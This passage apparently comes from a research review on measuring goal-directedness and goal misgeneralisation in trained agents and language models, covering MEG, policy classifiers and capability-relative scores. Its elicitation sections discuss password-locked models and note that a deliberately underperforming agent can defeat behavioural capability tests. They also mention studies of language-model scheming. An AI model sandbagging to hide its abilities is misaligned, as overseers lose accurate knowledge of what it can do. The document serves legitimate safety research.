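| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The paper reports that goal-directedness towards the true reward decreased as the task became easier. This holds up to three squares, but the score rises slightly at four. The unknown-goal score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by accident. The network therefore learned a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for, as in the right-hand edge example.

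With a single goal square, the unknown-goal search gave a lower score than the true reward did. If the network can represent the true reward, the real maximum can't be lower, so the search probably missed the best utility function. These small experiments used policies computed in advance. The algorithms ran and behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but none of the policies tested had learned the wrong goal.

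### Mice without cheese, stones and black holes

Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are to MEG. They use the case of the mouse in a grid without cheese to argue that the definition would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They concede in a footnote that MEG gives such a mouse a score of 0, the score for pure chance, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

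MacDermott and colleagues treat 0 as an amount of evidence, not as a rank as in that reply, and add that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse that badly wants cheese scores 0 in an empty grid, just as the marker planner would on a board with no marker. To get evidence of its goal, the mouse has to be tested in a grid with cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the mouse with a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. The stone has only one possible action, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0, and they accept that the causal-influence property may already handle this case. In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They suspect that the verdict depends on how one draws the causal model, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states with equal utility.

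The definition handles that version too. If every policy has the same expected utility, M_U contains only the uniform policy and the score is 0, whether or not the model has an arrow from the move to the outcome. Their suspicion is justified when the tester doesn't fix a utility function. If "entered from the left" is among the target variables, a mouse that always goes left can get a positive score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that scores are relative in this way and points out that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit, because each score belongs to a stated candidate goal.

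Another objection is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to distinguish such goals without precise definitions that would be impractical outside toy examples. MEG does need those definitions, but once it has them, it can separate goals that predict different moves on at least one board. If the goals predict the same moves, MEG gives them equal scores or scores the narrower one higher.

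Their objection about computability uses the example of two mice that smell the same cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop and the probabilities no longer factor as MEG requires. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The mice may also reason about each other, so a move away from the cheese could be a bluff.

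The difficulty arises partly because the example has each mouse react to a decision the other is making at the same instant, which is impossible. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, there is no loop. A tester can also fix one mouse's policy, treat it as part of the environment and compute MEG for the other, because scoring a policy doesn't require solving the game. That score applies only against the fixed policy and could change once the opponent adapts.

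The broader objection about how much the method requires still holds. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings, and that it requires running other policies in the environment, which can't be done with recorded behaviour alone.

### Sampling policies instead of naming goals

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera take a different approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They don't ask how well one goal predicts a policy. They ask whether the policy looks like something that would come from optimising a reward function at all. They generate policies in three ways:

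- *Uniform policy sampling* picks an action at random for each state.
- *Uniform reward sampling* gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then finds an optimal policy.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* gives random rewards to only some of the transitions, then finds an optimal policy.

The sparse version stands in for simple goals, because it takes less information to specify a few rewards than to specify one for every transition. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is a ratio of probabilities, for example

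G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random rewards) / P(π₀ | random policies).

With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. If one in 100,000 random reward functions produces a given policy, that policy's G is about 10. Counting these reward functions directly is impractical because a tiny change in the rewards can alter the optimal policy. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on an equal mix of policies produced by random rewards and policies chosen uniformly at random. If the classifier assigns probability c to a policy π₀ having come from random rewards, Bayes' rule gives G = c/(1 − c). A policy equally likely to have come from either source has c = 0.5 and G = 1.

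For the main experiment, they generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions. Each action led to a single next state, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. They solved half the environments for sparse random rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 and assigned random policies to the other half. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell the two halves apart.

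The best single predictor was whether the policy took self-loops. The second best was the number of states directly reachable along its path, and the third was the number of steps before it began to repeat itself. Combining these features improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the regression. Policies rated as goal-directed took fewer self-loops and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera connect this to earlier theoretical work on optimal policies that seek power by keeping their options open.

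A simpler reading is that the number of self-loops is evidence of how a policy was generated, but only weak evidence of whether it pursues a goal. A random policy picks a self-loop in at least a quarter of the states on average, which is at least two or three of the ten. An optimal policy usually needs only one good place to stay and travels there from everywhere else. But a policy that circles aimlessly through all ten states would look goal-directed because it takes no self-loops, while one that aims to leave everything as it found it would look random because it takes many.

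The classifier also did worse in environments where transitions were random and self-loops weren't guaranteed. In such environments, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions seemed almost uniformly distributed, and the most frequent one appeared one to three times. If these environments also had ten states and four actions, that test was too weak to show uniformity, because the most frequent policy would appear only two or three times even if three quarters of all policies could never be optimal. The features and classifiers also failed to separate sparse rewards from dense ones.

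### What the classifier had learned

Xu and Rivera tested this more directly in Taxi, a standard game with 500 states and six actions in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and a graph neural network learned to tell the two groups apart. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy trained on the game's normal reward, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The network's ratings should have fallen, but they stayed roughly the same.

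Next they swapped the damaged policies' actions in pairs. In Taxi, this exchanges north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The policies still stayed in place in the same states as before, but everywhere else the taxi drove the opposite way. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were detecting something like how often a policy stays where it is. In a separate test, altering trained policies so that they stayed in place less often raised their ratings.

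*Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a blog post from the same project, reports better results with a slightly different set-up, in which the sparse rewards lay only on final states. The ratings matched the researchers' intuitions about which policies were coherent, including the damaged ones. Trained taxi policies also looked more like products of sparse rewards, whereas the paper's classifiers grouped them with dense rewards. But the post's ratings began to decline for agents trained for more than 10,000 episodes, even though longer training should not make a successful driver less goal-directed. The post concludes that the classifier may not be measuring coherence as robustly as hoped. The ratings change too much with the sampling method and the length of training to be used yet to judge an unfamiliar policy.

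Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-7B, on maths problems with a training signal from one token, ten tokens or every token, then trained classifiers on its internal activations. The classifiers ranked the three kinds of model correctly on a second dataset. They can therefore detect how sparse the training signal was, but this is evidence about goals only if sparse training produces goals.

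Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that one can read goals from a model's internals in this way. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. Their test used raw weights rather than activations or behaviour, so it doesn't directly contradict the result with Llama.

### Success minus triviality

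In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, Adam Shimi proposes scoring a policy across a set of environments. A goal specifies which states count as success in each environment. For each environment, Shimi takes the share of starting states from which the policy reaches a goal state, counting only starts from which that is possible. Shimi then subtracts the goal's *triviality*, averages over the environments, and replaces any negative result with 0.

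Triviality is 1 divided by the number of steps a random policy needs to have a given chance of being in a goal state. If a policy reaches the goal from 90% of the starts and a random policy needs 20 steps, the score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If a random policy needs two steps, even a policy that always reaches the goal scores 0.5. If the marker moves, an agent that heads for the old cell would keep its score for that cell and lose its score for the marker, so the shift would need no separate analysis.

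Shimi adds measures of how simple the goal is, how quickly the policy reaches it, and how well it explains individual moves to this score. He also requires the goal to have a shorter description than the policy, which excludes goals that merely copy what the policy does. But he doesn't specify the threshold for the random policy, and he tested none of this on an agent.

In the comments, John Wentworth objected that the formulas were proxies, chosen from many that would have seemed equally plausible. For example, adding a constant to the value function changes Shimi's measure of how well a goal explains the moves, although the goal stays the same. Shimi later agreed with him. MEG avoids this fault because rescaling or shifting the utility function doesn't change its score.

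| Measure | What the tester needs | What it returns | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Trajectories, and weighted lists of goals and rules | Probability that a goal explains the runs better than a rule | Random behaviour with rule-following |
| MEG for a named goal | Trajectories, a utility function, and the ability to run other policies in the environment | Nats of evidence over random behaviour | Strength of pursuit with skill and difficulty; a plan with a stored route; pursuit with avoidance, if unsigned |
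| MEG for an unknown goal | The same, with target variables or a class of utility functions instead of one goal | Highest score in the class, often only a lower bound | A broad goal with a narrow one; a final goal with a step towards it |
| Sampled-policy classifier | Many random and optimised policies from similar environments, but no named goal | Likelihood ratio, with 1 as neutral | Goal pursuit with rarely staying put, or with details of training |
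| Success minus triviality | A set of environments, the successful states in each, and a threshold for random behaviour | A score from 0 to 1 for each goal | Lack of skill with lack of a goal; a plan with a rule that succeeds as often |
| Performance relative to capability | A task, and separate measurements of the relevant capabilities | 1 for full use of capability, 0 for random performance, negative for worse than random | Low effort with an overestimate of capability |

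## Measuring capability separately from the goal

An agent that reaches the marker in only 30% of its runs may be doing its best, or it may be capable of much more without using that capability. MEG gives the same score in both cases. For this reason, Arghal and colleagues call capability a confounder, and they tested their language model's basic skills before judging its goals.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recalls cognitive scientists' distinction between having a capacity and showing it on a particular occasion. One failed test doesn't prove that an ability is missing. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she misunderstood the question. A language model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) separates capability, what a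 model can do, from propensity, what it tends to choose.

### When a failing agent still counts as capable

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation depends on this separation, so they also define capability. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to perform it well there. The tuning may be a better prompt or training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation therefore occurs when an untuned model fails at the intended goal in the test setting and performs some other task well, but a little tuning would make it pursue the intended goal well there.

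Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and hope for a better one. Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that capability evaluation became a major subfield before anyone examined what "capability" meant.

Sometimes the failing run itself provides much of the evidence of capability. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it asked the user for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, and after the user replied "6" it gave the right answer, so it could clearly add. To check whether it could also have answered without asking, the tester could include a sample dialogue with no unknowns.

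The agent that followed a misleading bot around the coloured spheres is a less certain case. It steered past obstacles and could observe its own penalties, so it had the information to notice the mistake. But the intended behaviour was to abandon the bot and find the correct order by exploring. Shah and colleagues list two capabilities for this agent, moving through the environment and imitating another agent. Neither shows that it could find the order by exploring, so a strict reading of their definition requires a further test.

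The sphere agent got stuck when its view was upside down. A short period of retraining might fix this, in which case the agent would count as capable of the task. Under the definition, the failure still would not be goal misgeneralisation, because getting stuck doesn't accomplish any other recognisable task.

### Predicting what full effort would achieve

A tester can avoid retraining if the task breaks down into parts. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues, tests a model on each part and uses the results to predict how well it could do on the whole task. Their "goal-directedness" is narrower than the general notion. It is the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has towards a goal someone has given it:

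GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max_{π* ∈ Π_c} E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

R_π is the return of the model's policy π, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. Π_c is the set of policies with the same relevant capabilities c, so the maximum is the highest return those capabilities allow. A model can score 1 on a task it performs badly if it does as well as its abilities permit. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated those abilities.

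Everitt and colleagues built their tasks from three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There are four composite tasks:

- *Information Gathering*: build the highest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- *Cognitive Effort*: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
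- *Plan and Execute*: do the same, but also build the towers. There is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one, and a 20% chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears.
- *Combined*: do all of this without being told the heights.

Separate subtasks test how accurately the model estimates a height, how many arrangements of blocks it can generate, how well it evaluates them, whether it picks the best, and whether it can build a requested arrangement.

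For Information Gathering, a simulation makes a prediction from the subtask results. It takes the true block heights from an actual run and adds to each an error drawn at random from those the model made when height estimation was its only task. It then chooses the two blocks that seem tallest and records their real combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions serves as the maximum in the formula. The other tasks use longer versions of the same procedure.

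### A worked example with three blocks

In one of the published transcripts, the blocks are 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm high. The three possible two-block towers are 17.26, 15.74 and 14.30 cm high, so choosing at random gives an average height of 15.77 cm.

In an invented example with two models, model A's errors in the height-estimation subtask are −0.5, 0 and +0.5 cm, equally often. Errors this small can't reverse the order of the two shorter blocks, which differ by 1.52 cm, so a model with A's measuring ability should always build the tallest tower. Model B makes mistakes when it averages its readings, and its errors are −2, 0 and +2 cm. Of the 27 equally likely combinations of errors for three blocks, 17 lead to the tallest tower, eight to the middle one and two to the lowest, for an average height of 16.59 cm.

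Suppose each model then does the whole task 30 times and builds the tallest tower 19 times, the middle one 9 times and the shortest twice.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.77 cm | 15.77 cm |
| Actual average | 16.61 cm | 16.61 cm |
| Predicted with full use of capability | 17.26 cm | 16.59 cm |
| Score | 0.56 | 1.02 |

The two models perform equally well, but A achieves only a little over half the improvement over random choice that its measuring ability allows, while B achieves all that its own ability allows. With thirty runs, the standard error of the actual average is about 0.17 cm, or 0.11 on A's score and 0.20 on B's, so B's 1.02 is indistinguishable from 1. The uncertainty is larger for models whose abilities allow little improvement over the random baseline, because that possible improvement is the score's denominator.

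Careless measurement doesn't always lower the score much. On these three blocks, a model that took one reading of each and chose the two highest would average about 17.15 cm. If its ability in isolation matched A's, it would still score about 0.92.

### What eight models did with their abilities

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask thirty times. Most models fell short of their predicted performance on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. Both seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the confidence intervals were too wide to be sure.

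The shortfall came largely from measurement. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when estimating heights was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so and built poor towers. In a run of the Information Gathering task, the same model measured the two most likely blocks four times each and built the best tower. Because its runs can differ this much, the model's average is more informative than either run.

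High ability didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement in isolation, but their scores were lower because they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that task but scored very high, because they made them about as often as expected from their separately measured abilities.

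The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property. Two other tests gave partial support. In one, a tower of fifteen blocks collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild matched the ranking for only five of the eight models, and the exceptions were the three Gemini models. The other test counted the readings each model took in the height-estimation subtask, and the median count matched the ranking except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

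The second comparison also shows that the subtask isn't a pure test of ability if the number of readings in it measures effort. A model that measures carelessly even when it has nothing else to do will seem less capable than it is, and its score on the full task will be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks demand less motivation than long tasks, and they cite the observed drop in performance as support. The drop does show that motivation or something else differs between the two, but it doesn't show that the subtasks bring out a model's full ability.

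The "something else" could be the skill of putting the parts together. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source models on tasks that combined simpler ones, and found that the models generally struggled to recognise and assemble the right skills. Showing them examples of the simple tasks could make them worse at the combined ones. Everitt and colleagues read their models' logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

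They also checked whether conversation length explained the weaker performance on the composite task. When they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the composite task, so length was not the main cause. But the researchers were now choosing each next step, so this check can't distinguish a model that lacks the skill to coordinate the steps from one that has it but doesn't use it.

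A low score also doesn't show what the model pursues instead. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and taking a single reading per block serves both goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the model pursued the goal in the prompt. To diagnose goal misgeneralisation, a tester would still have to score the behaviour against a rival goal.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested here, and the study left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. *ReplicationBench* (2025) offers indirect evidence from later systems, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had three attempts at replicating each of a set of astrophysics papers. The best model averaged only 22%, but every model's best attempts scored well above its average. The best-performing agent's median run lasted more than twelve times as long as the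 worst agent's, and *ReplicationBench* attributes part of the difference in scores to persistence. It did not measure the component skills separately, so its results can't separate the effect of persistence from that of ability.

Many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) instead infers several abilities at once from the pattern of successes and failures across tasks with different demands. An agent that fails only on distant markers probably has a different weakness from one that fails only on markers behind walls, even if both succeed equally often. The method needs a model of which abilities each task requires, and if that model omits a goal the agent has, the method may count a preference as a weakness.

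### Changing the incentive but not the task

A simpler test keeps the task fixed and varies the agent's reason to do it well. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that there was no point in trying because its answer didn't matter. On Information Gathering, encouragement improved its performance and discouragement worsened it, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, the model performed far below what its measured abilities predicted.

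If performance rises when only the incentive changes, the agent was not using its full ability before. If performance doesn't rise, that is only weak evidence that the agent had no unused ability, because it may have ignored or misunderstood the new instruction instead of already doing its best. The new instruction must also not teach the agent how to do the task. "Try harder" meets that condition, but "measure each block ten times" supplies part of the plan and so tests a different ability.

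A strong incentive can also create the tendency a tester wants to measure. *Instrumental Choices* uses few nudges because an earlier study found little scheming by language models under realistic conditions, and found that it depended heavily on whether prompts encouraged agency. Testers can use strong encouragement to find out what an agent can do, but they have to judge its usual goal under ordinary instructions.

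An agent trained on a single game takes no instructions, so a tester would have to change its rewards instead. New rewards affect such an agent only if it can observe them or keeps learning, and if it keeps learning, the test becomes a test of retraining.

### Retraining the agent briefly

A tester can apply Shah and colleagues' definition directly by briefly retraining the failing agent on the intended behaviour and training a fresh agent on the same task for comparison. If the failing agent learns the behaviour much sooner, it probably already had most of the capability it needed.

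The tester should retrain the agent with the marker in a few positions and test it in others, because an agent can learn to reach one new position without learning to follow the marker. On the five-by-five board, the lookup table goes to the old cell at (5,3) when the marker moves to (3,5). Retraining it to reach (3,5) requires changing only four of its entries, so it would learn quickly, but it would still miss the marker the next time it moved.

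Researchers have tested methods for eliciting hidden abilities on language models whose abilities they had hidden themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning also often worked, though less reliably, if someone could judge the answers.

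*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on models of this type. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing examples in the prompt or writing the start of the answer for the model worked moderately well, while adjusting the model's internal activations was ineffective. Failed prompting is therefore weaker evidence that an ability is missing than failed fine-tuning. In both studies the researchers knew that the ability was there, and the 2024 team warns that failures in its locked models differ from those that arise naturally. An agent that deliberately underperforms can defeat any behavioural test of capability, because the tester sees only the ability the agent shows.

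"Quickly" also needs a measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish *eliciting* an ability that a model already has from *teaching* it a new one. Accuracy before training can't separate the two, since a hidden ability and an absent one may give the same score. They propose counting the information that training adds. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it learns from that example, and let L be the average loss of the finished model on new examples. With n training examples, the excess description length is

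EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L), summed from i = 1 to n.

Suppose each example is a yes-or-no question and a model guessing at random has a loss of 1 bit per question. If one example is enough to bring out the right answers, the loss then falls to almost zero and the EDL is about 1 bit. If the model guesses through 200 examples before learning the rule, the EDL is about 200 bits. If the labels are random, the loss stays at 1 bit before and after training, and the EDL is about zero however long training lasts.

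*Bits That Count* reports that when training elicits an ability, a few bits from a single example can unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured the size of the change to the model instead, and found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap. These results make brief retraining a reasonable test for language models. But the EDL depends on the training algorithm, and an easy rule takes few bits to teach to any learner, so a tester who finds a low value still needs to compare the model with a fresh one. Donoway and colleagues also note that learning the answer format improves performance early in training, which a tester could mistake for a new ability.

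Retraining shows what the original agent could do, but the retrained agent may have a different goal. The tester should therefore infer the original agent's apparent goal from runs recorded before retraining.

### Counting the training a newcomer needs

All these tests measure whether the agent could achieve the intended goal. In a comment on Mikulik's note on two-dimensional robustness, a user named William_S suggests measuring how competent an agent is at whatever it does after the shift. The tester infers a reward function from that behaviour, trains a new system until it scores as well on that reward, and counts the training steps. More steps mean the original agent had kept more of its capability. William_S hoped this method would depend less on human judgement of what counts as competent.

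On the board with the moved marker, the tester would infer a reward for reaching (5,3) from the old-cell planner, and a new agent would need a fair amount of practice to match the planner. A new agent would match a randomly wandering agent almost immediately, whatever reward the tester inferred. An agent that pushes against a wall would also score low, since the best-fitting reward might be for standing next to the wall, which is easy to learn.

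The method assumes that inverse reinforcement learning finds the right reward. If it treats the agent as nearly optimal, it will interpret mistakes as preferences, and a clumsy agent will seem skilled at an odd goal. The count also depends on how the new system learns. Learning from a reward that comes only at the end of a long maze may take a lot of training, even if the resulting skill is simple. William_S proposed the count for comparing systems, which would require using the same learner, starting point and tuning for each. The comment describes a procedure but reports no experiment.

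### A planner with two learned models

Testers can separate capability from the goal most directly when the agent stores them separately. The planner that Ngo and colleagues describe makes predictions with a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and represents its goal with a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ). PlaNet, an existing agent they discuss, works this way. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its plan accordingly.

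On the five-by-five board with both changes, the marker is at (3,5) and a wall stands at (3,1). The intended reward is +1 for reaching the marker and −1 for entering the old cell. A planner may have an old map, which omits the wall, or an accurate one, and its reward model may assign more reward to the marker or to the old cell.

| Reward model favours | Old map | Accurate map |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | Stuck at (2,1), return 0 | Reaches the marker, return +1 |
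| The old cell | Stuck at (2,1), return 0 | Reaches the old cell, return −1 |

With the old map, both planners push against the same wall, so watching them on this board cannot reveal which goal each one has. An accurate map fully fixes the first planner. It also helps the second planner navigate, but that planner's return falls from 0 to −1. A developer who looked only at the return might conclude that the new map was faulty and remove it, but the planner needs both the new map and a corrected reward model.

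To test whether an agent lacks capability or has the wrong goal, a tester can improve its predictions without changing its goal, then record where it goes and how much reward it receives. If the intended return rises, lack of capability was at least part of the problem. If the agent instead gets better at reaching a rival goal, its goal is wrong. If nothing changes, the tester has learned little about the goal, because better predictions may not have supplied the ability the agent lacked.

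A consistent failure can come from a capability fault as well as a wrong goal, so it still needs a capability test. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, a steady tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the inconsistency of its answers. It describes failures dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But the planner with the old map and the right reward model stops at (2,1) in every run, so its error is all bias even though its only fault is the map. The split does identify random wandering well.

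Most neural networks don't store their predictions and goals in parts that a tester can replace, but a tester can still give the agent information it would otherwise have to work out. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. It measures a model's performance on a task when the model works alone, when it receives correct answers to the prerequisite steps, and when it receives false ones. If correct answers raise performance, the model was making mistakes in the earlier steps. In the block tasks, a tester could tell the model the true heights. If it then built the right towers, poor measurement had been the problem, and the tester could use the isolated height-estimation subtask to find out whether the model couldn't measure better or had stopped too soon.

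## Running the comparison on trained game agents

Langosco and colleagues applied the diagnosis to neural networks trained on modified video games, in work first made public in 2021 and published in 2022. The games came from Procgen, a suite that generates a new layout for every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. By default, each agent was trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It saw only the screen image, and in most experiments it never encountered the changed levels during training.

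| Game | Training levels | Changed levels | What the agent did | Proposed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end, beside a wall | Coin in a random reachable place | Usually ran past the coin to the end | Move right |
| Maze I | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner | Reach the top right corner |
| Maze II | A yellow line, anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line, anywhere | Chose the gem 89% of the time | Reach the yellow object |
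| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest | Collect keys |

The researchers proposed these goals by hand, and the behaviour was consistent across several training runs with different random seeds. In the first three games, the proposed and intended goals coincide perfectly in training. Keys and Chests is different because keys are only a means to the reward. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key.

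On the changed levels half the keys are useless, but the agent took detours to collect them all. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display at the top of the screen. This mistake is better evidence of a key-collecting goal than the detours are, because an agent that only wanted a few spare keys would have no reason to chase icons.

It is less clear whether the detours made the reward "low". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the 2022 paper never formally defines the term. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of the last chest by only about 5%. If an agent gathers every key and then opens every chest, its reward could count as low or not, depending on the definition. Langosco and colleagues report a much lower reward on the changed levels than in training, but that comparison is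 fair only if the agent can open as many chests on the changed levels as in training.

### Sorting the CoinRun runs

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 for touching the coin, which ends the run. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents and varied how often the coin was in a random place during training. They then counted two outcomes:

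- *Capability failure*: the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

They counted capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralisation on levels with randomly placed coins, so the two rates describe different runs. The capability failure rate shows how well an agent had learned to play, but not how much of that skill it kept when the coins were moved. It probably kept most of it, because the enemies and obstacles stayed the same. To measure capability robustness directly, a tester would also have to count deaths and stalls on the changed levels.

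Collecting the coin doesn't prove that the agent was seeking it, because the coin may lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. In an invented example, an agent blind to the coin misses it in 60% of runs, and a trained agent misses it in 54%. The trained agent therefore collects the coin in 46% of runs. But if it seeks and reaches the coin in a share s of runs and ignores it in the rest, then (1 − s) × 0.60 = 0.54, so it seeks the coin in only 10% of runs.

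Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end had a lower rate of goal misgeneralisation than this baseline. The coin may have attracted it slightly, or it may sometimes have died before reaching the end, which also lowers the rate. The comparison is therefore fair only if the baseline treats such runs the same way.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 with the standard 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. The paper shows the rates of misgeneralisation only in a plot.

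This result shows that the same kind of network can learn to seek the coin, but not that the failing agent could have done so. The researchers trained new agents instead of retraining that one, and they note that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. That would matter under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition. The natural test would be to retrain the failing agent briefly on a few levels with randomly placed coins.

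### Letting the agent through the wall

In training, the coin was at the end of the level, where there was also a tall wall. The goals "move right" and "go to the wall" therefore predict the same run until the agent reaches the wall. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or come back after passing through, while one trying to move right should keep going.

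The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. If it had a 2.6% chance of stopping or turning back each time, there would be only about a 5% chance of it keeping going in all 114 cases. For this agent, the result clearly favours "move right" over "go to the wall".

Other goals fit equally well, such as reaching the furthest point on the map. A rule without a goal may fit too, such as "keep pressing right, and jump when something is in the way". Training runs ended when the agent touched the coin at the wall, so training did little to shape how it behaves past that point.

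Langosco and colleagues didn't calculate the agent and device models for these trained policies, so the evidence that the agent pursues a goal is less formal than for the scripted gridworld paths. The agent reaches the end of varied levels, which rules out a memorised list of moves but doesn't rule out a good set of reflexes. A level with a detour that first leads a long way left would be a harder test.

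Unlike the networks trained on Procgen, a decision tree lets a tester see directly which observations determine each move. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes a way to learn a policy in this form.

### When the policy and its value estimates disagree

The CoinRun agent had two parts that learned together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates the value of each state, meaning the reward still to come. Training makes a move more likely if its result is better than the critic expected:

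advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the step and V is the critic's estimate. (The algorithm that the researchers used, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, combines such differences over several steps.) The critic thus teaches the actor, and one might expect both to favour the same outcome.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. High values near the end are correct in training, where the agent has already passed most of the dangers and the coin is close, but wrong on the changed levels, where the coin may be far behind.

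In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor walked through the wall even though the critic assigned lower values to the states beyond it. A tester's best guess at the agent's goal from these value estimates would have been "go to the wall", but the trajectories contradict it.

The actor and critic can differ in states they never reach during training, because nothing in training makes them agree there. Langosco and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

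### Colour, shape and what the agent can see

In Maze II, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which had the right colour, and a red line, which had the right shape. Excluding levels where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, 95% confidence interval about 82% to 94%). If the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, this is goal misgeneralisation.

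*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that shrinking the game's frames from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees them made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. An agent with no preference, which went to the visible object when only one was visible and otherwise chose at random, would therefore reach the gem first in about 65% of runs. The observed 89% is well above that, so visibility alone doesn't explain it, but the chance baseline should be 65% rather than 50%.

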